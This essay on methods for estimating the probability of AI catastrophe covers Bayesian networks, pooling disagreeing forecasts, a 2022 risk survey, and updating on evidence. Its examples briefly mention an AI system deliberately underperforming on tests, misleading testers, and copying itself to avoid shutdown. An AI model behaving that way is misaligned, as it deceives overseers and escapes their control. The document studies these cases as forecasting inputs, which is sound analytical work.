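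Specialists can also recognise a bad input. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly replacing three of them and their rationales with false ones. He objected to all three. This was a small test, but nobody could run it on the probability that people lose control of AI by 2100, because nobody knows what a normal figure looks like. The method's designers hope to extend it to loss of control, though they note that no baseline without AI exists there. Long-run catastrophes are also risks in which rare events cause most of the damage, and the designers warn that the method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

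### Missing factors

Readers of the 2026 tree complained mostly about what it left out. One wanted it to ask whether AI capabilities will take off slowly or quickly, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another said their own forecast depended most on the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a strong treaty banning dangerous development. Both considered the question about an internal model irrelevant. The team replied that any shared structure will contain parts that some people find essential and others meaningless. They added that users can change the period the forecast covers, but this doesn't address the first reader's point about takeoff speed, since a fast and a slow takeoff can both happen within 30 years.

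A tree can omit a factor and still give the correct total. Suppose the user's 0.10 chance of catastrophe in worlds with several AI systems comes from a 0.7 chance that alignment is hard, with a 0.13 chance of catastrophe if it is and a 0.03 chance if it isn't. Then 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.10, and she can enter that figure without mentioning alignment. But she has to do the averaging in her head, and if she learns that alignment is easy, she has to revise the figures for several kinds of world by hand, whereas in a Bayesian network she would change one node. Almost everyone can accept the tree's four questions, partly because they avoid the factors people argue about, but this also makes the tree less useful for finding out why people disagree.

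Leaving out a route to the outcome lowers its estimated probability. Modellers can allow for unknown routes with a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens in some way the model doesn't describe. In the example of the two ways into a computer system, a leak of 0.1 would raise the chance of success from 0.65 to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.685. Murray and colleagues set their leaks to zero for simplicity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk because they cover so few scenarios. A lower bound can still help to compare safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

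### Arrows that are guesses

The probabilities in a network don't show whether its arrows point the right way. In the five-factor network, growth influences power. A forecaster who instead believes that a few rich developers make growth fast could put 0.71 on concentrated power, with fast growth at 0.79 if power is concentrated and 0.48 if it is dispersed. Apart from rounding, the two networks give every combination of growth and power the same probability, so data on how often they occur together couldn't show which network is right. If a government slowed growth from outside, concentrated power would become less likely under the first network, but its probability wouldn't change under the second.

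Some influences run in both directions, such as those between accidents and regulation, and an ordinary Bayesian network can't represent a loop. Giving each factor a separate node for each date avoids the loop, but ten factors at three dates make thirty nodes, each with its own probability table. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models are instead snapshots, with one likely line of attack against one fixed defence, although attackers and defenders both adapt from month to month. A snapshot might be adequate for the next year, but running a model to 2100 means assuming that the same arrows will still hold after institutions, companies and AI systems have changed.

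Modellers can also easily overlook arrows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates the ability to prevent a catastrophe from the ability to recover from one, but warns that the same institutions may support both. If a network omits those institutions as a common parent, recovery becomes a second, independent chance of survival in the model, even though the event that defeated prevention may also have destroyed the means of recovery.

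### Conditional questions that few people can answer

A network needs fewer probabilities than a full tree, but those that remain are often harder to estimate than they look. A group of researchers who discussed the Analytica model in 2023 had trouble assuming the premise that alignment is hard when estimating the next one. Alignment could be hard in a world where aligned systems already help with defence, in one where earlier accidents have made people cautious, or in one where a dangerous system appears without warning. To judge the next premise, a person has to imagine all of these worlds, estimate the chance of serious damage in each and average the results. The group also thought that $1 trillion of damage was an unnatural intermediate step for some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

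Splitting a hard question into narrower ones helps only up to a point. Murray and colleagues found that experts can often judge a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, from their general knowledge of how such attempts turn out. If the question is too narrow, each expert may imagine a different method of attack, and the combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Jackson and Raman's workshop participants were also sceptical of detailed models in areas with little data, because they thought the extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy and make the results depend on poorly supported assumptions.

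The work is also slow. One ransomware model had ten components and five levels of AI ability for each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Cybersecurity has many specialists with direct experience of attacks, whereas a network of long-run outcomes would need people who understand AI, politics and economics well enough to judge how they will interact in conditions nobody has seen.

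### Ranges sampled as if they were independent

A model can represent dependence between events and still lose it when its inputs are ranges. The 2026 tree has two modes for combining ranges. The "worst case" mode sets every input to whichever end of its range gives the highest total, then to whichever end gives the lowest. The "independent" mode draws each input separately. Herrington generally recommends the independent mode but says the worst case can be useful for seeing the full range of results a user finds plausible.

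Sampling the inputs independently makes sense only if the forecaster could be wrong about each one for a different reason. Suppose a forecast multiplies five inputs, and each is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The product then ranges from 0.03 to 0.59. If the inputs vary independently, the highest and lowest products each have a probability of 1/32. If all five inputs depend on one assumption, such as whether alignment is hard, each of those products has a probability of 1/2. In that case, independent sampling greatly understates the forecaster's uncertainty. A forecaster who can't tell which case applies should calculate the range both ways.

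Assuming independence can also bias the average. The cyber models leave out any link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect more people to try when success is likely. In the earlier invented example, if 5 attackers with a 1% chance of success and 15 attackers with a 5% chance are equally likely, the averages are still 10 attackers and 3%, but the expected damage is $16 million a year instead of $12 million.

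The workshop report says that most current models assume independent inputs and that this is "rarely justified", since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But adding correlations that nobody can estimate may introduce more error than it removes, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten in a model with five inputs to 45 in a model with ten. As a simple partial remedy, the cyber models take all the inputs in each run from the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about everything, that run uses pessimistic values throughout.

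Some common causes affect every input at once. Murray and colleagues give the example of tests that underestimate what an AI system can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly. All the benchmark scores would then be too low, and so would every estimate based on them. They expect this possibility would matter more than any other input in a model that included it.

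The workshop participants largely agreed that forecasters should build several models with different structures instead of seeking a single best one. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but rank the same safety measures in the same order, and that ranking may be enough to make a decision. But agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. For example, the Analytica model and Carlsmith's calculation would give similar estimates of the risk from power-seeking AI if a user entered his numbers, because both multiply the probabilities of the same six premises.

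## Uncertain inputs and disagreeing experts

Two people can both give a stage a probability of 0.5 and mean different things. One thinks the outcome is a matter of luck, like a coin toss, while the other thinks the stage is either almost certain or almost impossible and can't tell which. A forecaster can record this difference by putting a distribution on the stage's probability, which means listing several values it might have and giving each a weight.

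A credence already expresses uncertainty, so a list of possible values for one makes most sense if each value goes with a condition that the forecaster could in principle learn about. For example, she might think that an AI takeover attempt would succeed with probability 0.9 if the system can copy itself faster than people can find the copies, and with probability 0.1 if it can't. If she gives each condition a weight of 0.5, her credence in success is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Only that average matters for a bet on this one stage, but the distribution also matters when she multiplies the probabilities of several uncertain stages.

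### Two stages that are each 0.1 or 0.9

Suppose a catastrophe needs two stages, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The chance that both happen depends on how the two probabilities are related.

| Relation between the two values | Possible products | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 (one quarter), 0.09 (one half), 0.81 (one quarter) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
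| Both high or both low | 0.01 (one half), 0.81 (one half) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One high, the other low | 0.09 (always) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

(In the second row any number from 0.01 to 0.81 would serve as the median, and 0.41 is the midpoint.)

The means follow from a general formula:

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

The covariance is the average product of the two values' deviations from their means. Each value is always 0.4 away from its mean of 0.5. If the values are independent, the positive and negative products cancel and the covariance is zero. If they rise and fall together, it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which raises the mean of their product from 0.25 to 0.41. If they move in opposite directions, it is −0.16, which lowers that mean to 0.09.

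Independent uncertainty therefore leaves the mean the same as if the forecaster had entered 0.5 for each stage, but it lowers the median. The ratio of mean to median grows with the number of stages, from about 2.8 with two stages to almost eight with four, where the mean is 0.0625 and the median is 0.0081. Uncertainty that the stages share, for instance because they all depend on how hard alignment is, also raises the mean.

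The mean is also her credence that both stages happen, because it weights the chance under each condition by that condition's probability. In the independent case she should bet at 0.25, even though there is a 75% chance that the product is 0.09 or less.

### A survey that produced a figure of 1.6%

The best-known attempt to apply this to AI is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay that is now mainly of historical interest. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if people invent AGI, and it said that an estimate of 3% would greatly change its plans.

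The author surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The author adapted the questions from Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that people invent AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a stage to exclude cases where somebody deliberately tells an AI system to cause a catastrophe.

| Stage, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
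|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
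| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six stages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Each figure except the products is a geometric mean of odds. Calculating one involves converting each person's probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the odds of all n people, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. Odds are zero at 0% and infinite at 100%, so the author replaced those answers with 1% and 99%.

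The author then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random. It multiplies the six answers to produce a synthetic forecast, which mixes different people's answers, as in the Analytica model. After 5,000 runs, the synthetic forecasts had an arithmetic mean of about 9.65% but a geometric mean of odds of only 1.6%. About a third were below 1%, about half were below 3%, and 7.6% were above 35%.

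From these results the author concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and that most people who study AI risk overestimate it by almost a factor of ten. The author's reasoning is that a high answer can't make up for a low one when the answers are multiplied. If four answers are 60% and one is 10%, the product is about 1%, even if the answer for the last stage is 100%.

That is true of any single synthetic forecast, but not of the mean of all the forecasts, because other runs draw higher answers. A commenter on the essay pointed out that when the answers are drawn independently, the mean of the synthetic forecasts must approach the product of the mean answers. The author calculated that product and got 9.74%, very close to the simulated 9.65%, so the 5,000 runs weren't needed to find the mean.

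So the fall from 18.7% to about 9.7% comes from changing the type of average used for each stage, not from uncertainty. The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers near 100%. For answers of 50% and 99%, for example, it is 91%, while the arithmetic mean is 74.5%. The further fall to 1.6% also comes from changing the type of average, this time for the results of multiplying the stages together, where very small numbers carry great weight.

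A few very low answers account for much of that last fall. When another commenter asked about outliers, the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose to around 7%. The author also tested only one model structure, having found no other published model with explicit stages and probabilities. A third commenter strongly suspected that a model with many separate routes to catastrophe would have given a much higher figure.

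### Which average a bettor should use

Commenters mainly disagreed about whether somebody should bet using a probability of 1.6% or 9.65%. One commenter argued for the arithmetic mean with a two-coin example. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player thinks these are equally likely. She wins only if both coins land heads, so her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of these chances is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%.

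Now suppose she can press a button that tosses the coins, pays her $80 if she wins and costs her $20 if she loses. If her probability is 25%, she expects to gain 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. If it is 9%, she expects to lose about $11 and doesn't press the button. If she repeated the whole procedure many times, with a new coin B each time, she would win about a quarter of the games and make about $5 per game, so using the geometric mean would lead her to refuse a good bet.

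The commenter had started with a simpler example, in which a fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% or 1% of the time. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, which is impossible because they must add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead fixes this case, because 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 average to even odds. It doesn't fix the game with the button, where the two possible chances aren't symmetric around 50%.

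In reply, the author agreed that the choice of average determines whether the essay should change the fund's betting odds. The author saw no principled reason to prefer either average, but still weakly preferred the geometric mean. The author also argued that any single number hides the distribution, which matters more to a funder. The contest rules also allowed entrants to use a different conception of probability than the fund's.

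A bettor, however, has a principled reason to use the arithmetic mean, because it is the probability of the event if the distribution correctly describes her uncertainty. Another commenter showed that the essay's own results rule out 1.6% as that probability. They give a 7.6% chance of living in a world with a risk above 35%, which alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7%.

The comparison with alien civilisations also fails here, because the numbers being averaged in the AI survey are already probabilities of the event in question. In the alien case the mean is a count, and we can infer little from it about the probability that the count is zero. The essay quotes an example from Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none.

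The author is right that the distribution can affect what people should do. In an example from the comments, a buyer hears that houses in an area have a 10% chance of fire each year. A builder then says the chance is 50% in houses wired by an electrician named Smith and 1% in the rest. The buyer should find out who wired the house before deciding whether to insure it, rewire it or sell. The author similarly recommends finding out whether people could contain a misaligned AI system. The answer to that question separated the high-risk synthetic forecasts from the low-risk ones better than the answer to almost any other.

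The spread in the simulation measures how much the survey's respondents disagree. It doesn't establish a one-in-three chance that we live in a world with a risk below 1%. To turn the spread into a distribution over possible worlds, we would also have to judge how likely each respondent is to be right. Because each respondent gave only one number per stage, we also can't tell how much their own probability might change with further knowledge. Someone who thinks survival depends on luck and someone who thinks alignment is either trivial or hopeless could both answer 50%.

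### Averaging answers and averaging worldviews

Drawing each answer from a different person also separates answers that belong to one respondent's worldview. In response to a commenter, the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the products, so the two methods can be compared.

| Average | Answers mixed across respondents | Each respondent's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |
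| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The arithmetic mean is nearly twice as high when each person's answers stay together, though missing answers affect the two columns slightly differently. The covariance formula implies that people who gave high answers to some stages tended to give high answers to others, as Carlsmith's reviewers seemed to do. The author thought the effect was too small to overturn the essay's conclusions, given how uncertain everything else was.

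The table also shows a larger discrepancy, between respondents' direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe and the estimates implied by their stage probabilities. The direct estimates have a geometric mean of odds of 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% obtained by multiplying each respondent's stage probabilities and averaging the results in the same way. Most of the fall from 23.2% to 1.6% therefore happens before any mixing. Some respondents must have given stage probabilities that imply a much lower risk than their direct estimate, and we can't tell from the survey which of the two they should have corrected.

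One of the commenters gave an extreme example of how averaging experts' answers stage by stage can distort the overall probability. Aida gives each of six stages a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each 99%. Multiplying the stages gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should say 47%. Averaging their answers for each stage gives 54.5%, and multiplying six of those gives only 2.6%. That would be correct if Aida and Bjorn were equally likely to be right about each stage, independently of the other stages. But their answers differ so consistently that they probably disagree about something more basic, in which case one of them is likely to be closer on every stage.

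The choice affects every full outcome, not just the worst one. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a probability of 0.9 to hard alignment and 0.9 to loss of control, the other gives 0.2 to each, and both treat the two factors as independent.

| Outcome | Average each factor, then multiply | Average the two worldviews |
|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment, control lost | 0.3025 | 0.425 |
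| Hard alignment, control kept | 0.2475 | 0.125 |
| Easy alignment, control lost | 0.2475 | 0.125 |
| Easy alignment, control kept | 0.2025 | 0.325 |

In both columns, hard alignment and loss of control each have a marginal probability of 0.55. But in the last column the two factors are dependent, even though neither forecaster thinks they are. If alignment is hard, the reader has reason to put more trust in the first forecaster, who expected it. The probability of losing control then rises from 0.55 to 0.425 / 0.55 = 0.77.

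Averaging worldviews doesn't always give the bad outcome a higher probability than averaging each factor first. If one forecaster gives 0.9 to hard alignment and 0.2 to loss of control, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.9, each gives both together a probability of 0.18. The average of their results is also 0.18, while averaging each factor first still gives 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025.

Averaging factor by factor makes most sense when the reader has reason to trust different people on different questions. She might take the probability that alignment is hard from machine-learning researchers and the probability that states cooperate from diplomats. Even then, she needs the diplomats to say how their answer would change if alignment were hard.

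### Forecasters who disagree by a factor of more than 100

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why such disagreements last. Its 2022 tournament revealed large differences between subject specialists and generalist forecasters over threats to humanity. In April and May 2023, the institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it worked together to find the source of their disagreement.

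According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so this gap doesn't show how far apart two experts typically are.

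Discussion did little to close the gap between the two groups. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued that if they had disagreed because they had seen different information or arguments, so much exposure to the other side should have moved them further. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It had only 22 participants and lasted two months, so it can't show that longer discussion or a different format would also fail.

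The organisers also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. An invented example is whether, by 2030, independent testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public archive of the study's data and code, includes participants' forecasts conditional on each crux.

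| | Chance that testers find one | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.6% | 0.067% | 0.12% |
| Concerned forecaster | 50% | 25% | 15% | 20% |

If the testers find such a system, the sceptic's estimate rises fivefold but is still only 0.6%, while the concerned forecaster's rises to 25%. Each forecaster also expects the other's estimate to move towards their own on average. By the sceptic's probabilities, the concerned forecaster's estimate will on average fall from 20% to 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16%. By the concerned forecaster's probabilities, the sceptic's will on average rise from 0.12% to 0.33%. Neither expects their own estimate to change on average, because it is already the weighted average of what they would believe after each possible result. They can therefore agree that a question is worth answering and still expect to disagree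 greatly once it is answered.

Part of the disagreement is about timing. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlights that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 0.12% between 2023 and 2100 would reach about 1.5% over 1,000 years. A sceptic who gives 0.12% for 2100 but a much higher figure for 1,000 years must therefore expect the yearly risk to rise after 2100. Such a sceptic may agree with the concerned group about the eventual effects of AI but expect them to take longer, in which case forecasts that end in 2100 overstate their disagreement.

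### Choosing a pooling rule

A reader who has only the two groups' figures and wants one number has to choose a pooling rule. The choice matters much more here than it would if the figures were close together.

| Rule | Result for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Multiplied odds, common prior of 1% | 2.9% |
| Multiplied odds, common prior of 50% | 0.03% |

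Tammet and colleagues worked out the conditions under which each of these rules gives exactly the right probability. The arithmetic mean is right when the two figures describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. They illustrate this with a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, and the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability of a yes is 0.55. The arithmetic mean therefore suits a reader who thinks one of two theories of how AI works is correct but can't tell which. If she finds one theory more credible, she should give its figure more weight.

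Multiplying odds is right when two people start from the same prior and then each see independent evidence. If both start at 0.5 and end at 0.8, each has found evidence that favours the claim by 4 to 1. Together the evidence favours it by 16 to 1, so the probability is 0.94. If they share any other prior, the reader has to divide the product of their odds by the prior odds, because the product counts the prior twice. Forecasters of AI mostly read the same papers and watch the same systems, so multiplying their odds would count much of the evidence twice.

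The geometric mean of odds is correct in some cases where people are overconfident. Suppose two people share a prior of 0.5 and each have independent evidence of 4 to 1, but both exaggerate it and report 16 to 1. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of their reports.

The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether the reader pools the forecasts before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 and another 0.1, and both then learn something that triples the odds. Their probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The geometric mean of odds gives a pooled probability of 0.25 before the news and 0.5 afterwards, and tripling the odds for 0.25 also gives 0.5. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 0.3 before the news and 0.5 afterwards, but tripling the odds for 0.3 gives 0.56.

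A reader who uses the arithmetic mean can remove the mismatch by also updating the weights she gives the two forecasters. The first gave the news a higher probability than the second did, by a ratio of 5 to 3, so the initially equal weights become 0.625 and 0.375. The average is 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.375 × 0.25 ≈ 0.56. She makes a mistake only if she keeps the weights equal after one forecaster has predicted the news better.

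Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who usually recommends combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds, notes that it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large evaluations. For models whose assumptions exclude one another, he recommends the arithmetic mean instead. This distinction is useful, but the sceptical and concerned groups fit neither case neatly. Each participant gave an overall judgement, which is a reason to use the geometric mean, yet the two groups' judgements seem to rest on incompatible pictures of the future. The evaluations don't show which method is better here, because nobody has been able to score forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100.

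The geometric mean of odds is also much more sensitive to tiny probabilities than the arithmetic mean. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. A forecaster who uses the geometric mean therefore needs to be confident that the sceptics can tell one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. With the arithmetic mean, the forecaster has to judge how much weight the concerned group deserves. Even a weight of 10% gives an overall risk of 2.1%, nearly all of it from that group.

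Tammet and colleagues simulated repeated bets to measure, in bits, the loss from using the wrong rule. Losing one bit halves the bettor's money. When the arithmetic mean was correct, using the geometric mean of odds lost only 0.002 bits per bet, while multiplying odds lost 0.085, enough to turn a steady gain into a loss. But for figures as far apart as 20% and 0.12%, their formula gives a loss of 0.14 bits per bet from using the geometric mean instead of the correct arithmetic mean. After ten such bets, the bettor would on average have a little over a third of the money they would have had using the correct rule.

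They also prove that, for two forecasts, these two averages and multiplied odds with a prior of 0.5 always fall on the same side of one half. Someone who only wants to know whether a catastrophe is more likely than not can therefore use any of the three. But decisions about rare disasters usually depend on much lower thresholds. A precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. If the precaution costs 5% of the loss, it is worth taking under the arithmetic mean of the two groups' forecasts but not under the geometric mean of odds.

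## How evidence changes the distribution, and what it may leave undecided

However a forecaster builds her starting distribution, she will keep getting new evidence about AI. If she can say how likely each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, the rules of probability determine how much it should change her credences.

### Updating in odds

The calculation is simplest in odds. In this form, Bayes' theorem is

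odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that humans will lose control of AI, or odds of 1 to 9. A developer then reports that its newest model misled testers in a few trials. She thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing by now if humans will eventually lose control, and a 50% chance if they won't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.2. Multiplying her odds by it gives 1.2 to 9, which is a probability of 1.2 / 10.2, or about 11.8%.

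Now suppose that a system copies itself onto other companies' computers and avoids shutdown for a month. If she had given this a 0.2 chance of happening this year on the first supposition and 0.02 on the second, the ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 9, and her probability rises to 53%. Both events are alarming, but the earlier one was almost as likely if people keep control, so it barely changes her probability.

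A year without such an escape is also evidence, though weak. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.98, which lowers a 10% credence only to 8.3%. Thirteen independent reports with a ratio of 1.2 each would move her slightly more than the single escape, because 1.2^13 is 10.7 and the escape's ratio is 10. But thirteen articles about the same test count as only one report.

### Evidence about one factor and evidence about a shared effect

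To update a whole distribution, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each full outcome by the probability of the evidence given that outcome, then divides each result by their total. If the evidence bears only on alignment, she multiplies the probabilities of all outcomes with hard alignment by one number and those of all outcomes with easy alignment by another. A product prior therefore gives a product posterior. If each likelier answer in the five-factor example starts at 0.7 and the evidence is twice as likely when alignment is hard, the probability of hard alignment rises to 1.4 / 1.7 = 0.82, and the probabilities for the other four factors stay the same.

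Evidence about a shared effect can make independent factors dependent, as learning about loss of control did in the five-factor network, but the direction of the dependence varies. Suppose an AI system breaks out of a test environment. One possible cause is that the system has aims its developers didn't intend, with a prior probability of 0.2. Another is that the test environment has a serious security flaw, with a prior probability of 0.3. The forecaster treats the causes as independent. What she should conclude after the accident depends on how they combine to produce it:

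- If either cause is enough, the chance of an accident might be 0.01 with neither cause, 0.4 with one and 0.5 with both.
- If an accident usually needs both, the chance might be 0.01 with neither, 0.02 with one and 0.5 with both.

| Probability that the system has unintended aims | Before the accident | After it | If investigators then find a flaw | If they rule a flaw out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
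| Either cause is enough | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| An accident usually needs both | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.33 |

In the first row, a flaw explains the accident and takes most of the suspicion off the system. In the second, a flaw confirms that the accident happened in the usual way, which makes unintended aims more likely. To find the direction in general, she can compare two products:

P(accident given both) × P(accident given neither)

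P(accident given only the first cause) × P(accident given only the second)

The accident makes the causes negatively dependent if the upper product is smaller and positively dependent if it is larger. The causes stay independent only if the products are equal.

A forecaster who updates each cause separately and then multiplies the probabilities will therefore make mistakes. In the first row, the accident raises the probability of a flaw to 0.67, and 0.46 × 0.67 gives 0.31 for both causes together, but the correct figure is 0.16. Most real incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, have several possible causes, so a forecaster can't keep treating her factors as independent after learning from a few accidents, even if they were independent at the start.

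### Forecasts that can already be scored

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 now have known answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

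| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but they didn't underestimate technology in general. They overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

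The last column contains likelihood ratios, which can be multiplied together only if the four results are independent. In that case, a reader who at first trusted the two groups' views of AI progress equally would favour the experts by 65 to 1. If one surprise, that AI improved quickly, explains all four results, the combined ratio should stay close to that of a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

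The institute's later panel, which surveys experts and superforecasters repeatedly, has underestimated AI again. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is less surprising than it sounds because 33% is only five of the test's 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three.

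In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that any AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, so most of the growth the panel expected in eight months had happened within three weeks.

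The panel has also raised its forecast of AI's importance to society. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters are probably adjusting too little after each surprise if the surprises keep being in the same direction, but a single rise is not evidence of bad forecasting.

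People who follow AI closely predicted benchmark results better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a forecasting newsletter or social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
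|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
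| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They were less accurate about events outside the tests. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the right starting figure, their fastest usual growth rate, a tripling in a year, would have produced only $19.2 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

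The AI 2027 scenario also contains dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the scenario's own team, estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace held throughout, a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months, and events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would come around the middle of 2029. The 2025 results can't test the scenario's most important claim, that AI will greatly accelerate its own development, because the scenario places most of that acceleration after 2025. The 65% figure is also an average across measures that differed, and the companies' revenue grew faster than in the scenario.

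According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, two of the team's members, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025, then brought them closer in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them, because of better models and evidence. Moving dates in both directions looks more like honest updating than always moving them the same way, though two reversals are too few to establish much.

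### From short-run accuracy to long-run credences

In the 2022 tournament, the people who forecast 2025 best disagreed about 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that accuracy so far provides little evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe. Short-run skill may still carry over to long-run forecasts, because with only 38 questions and little difference in accuracy between the groups, a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

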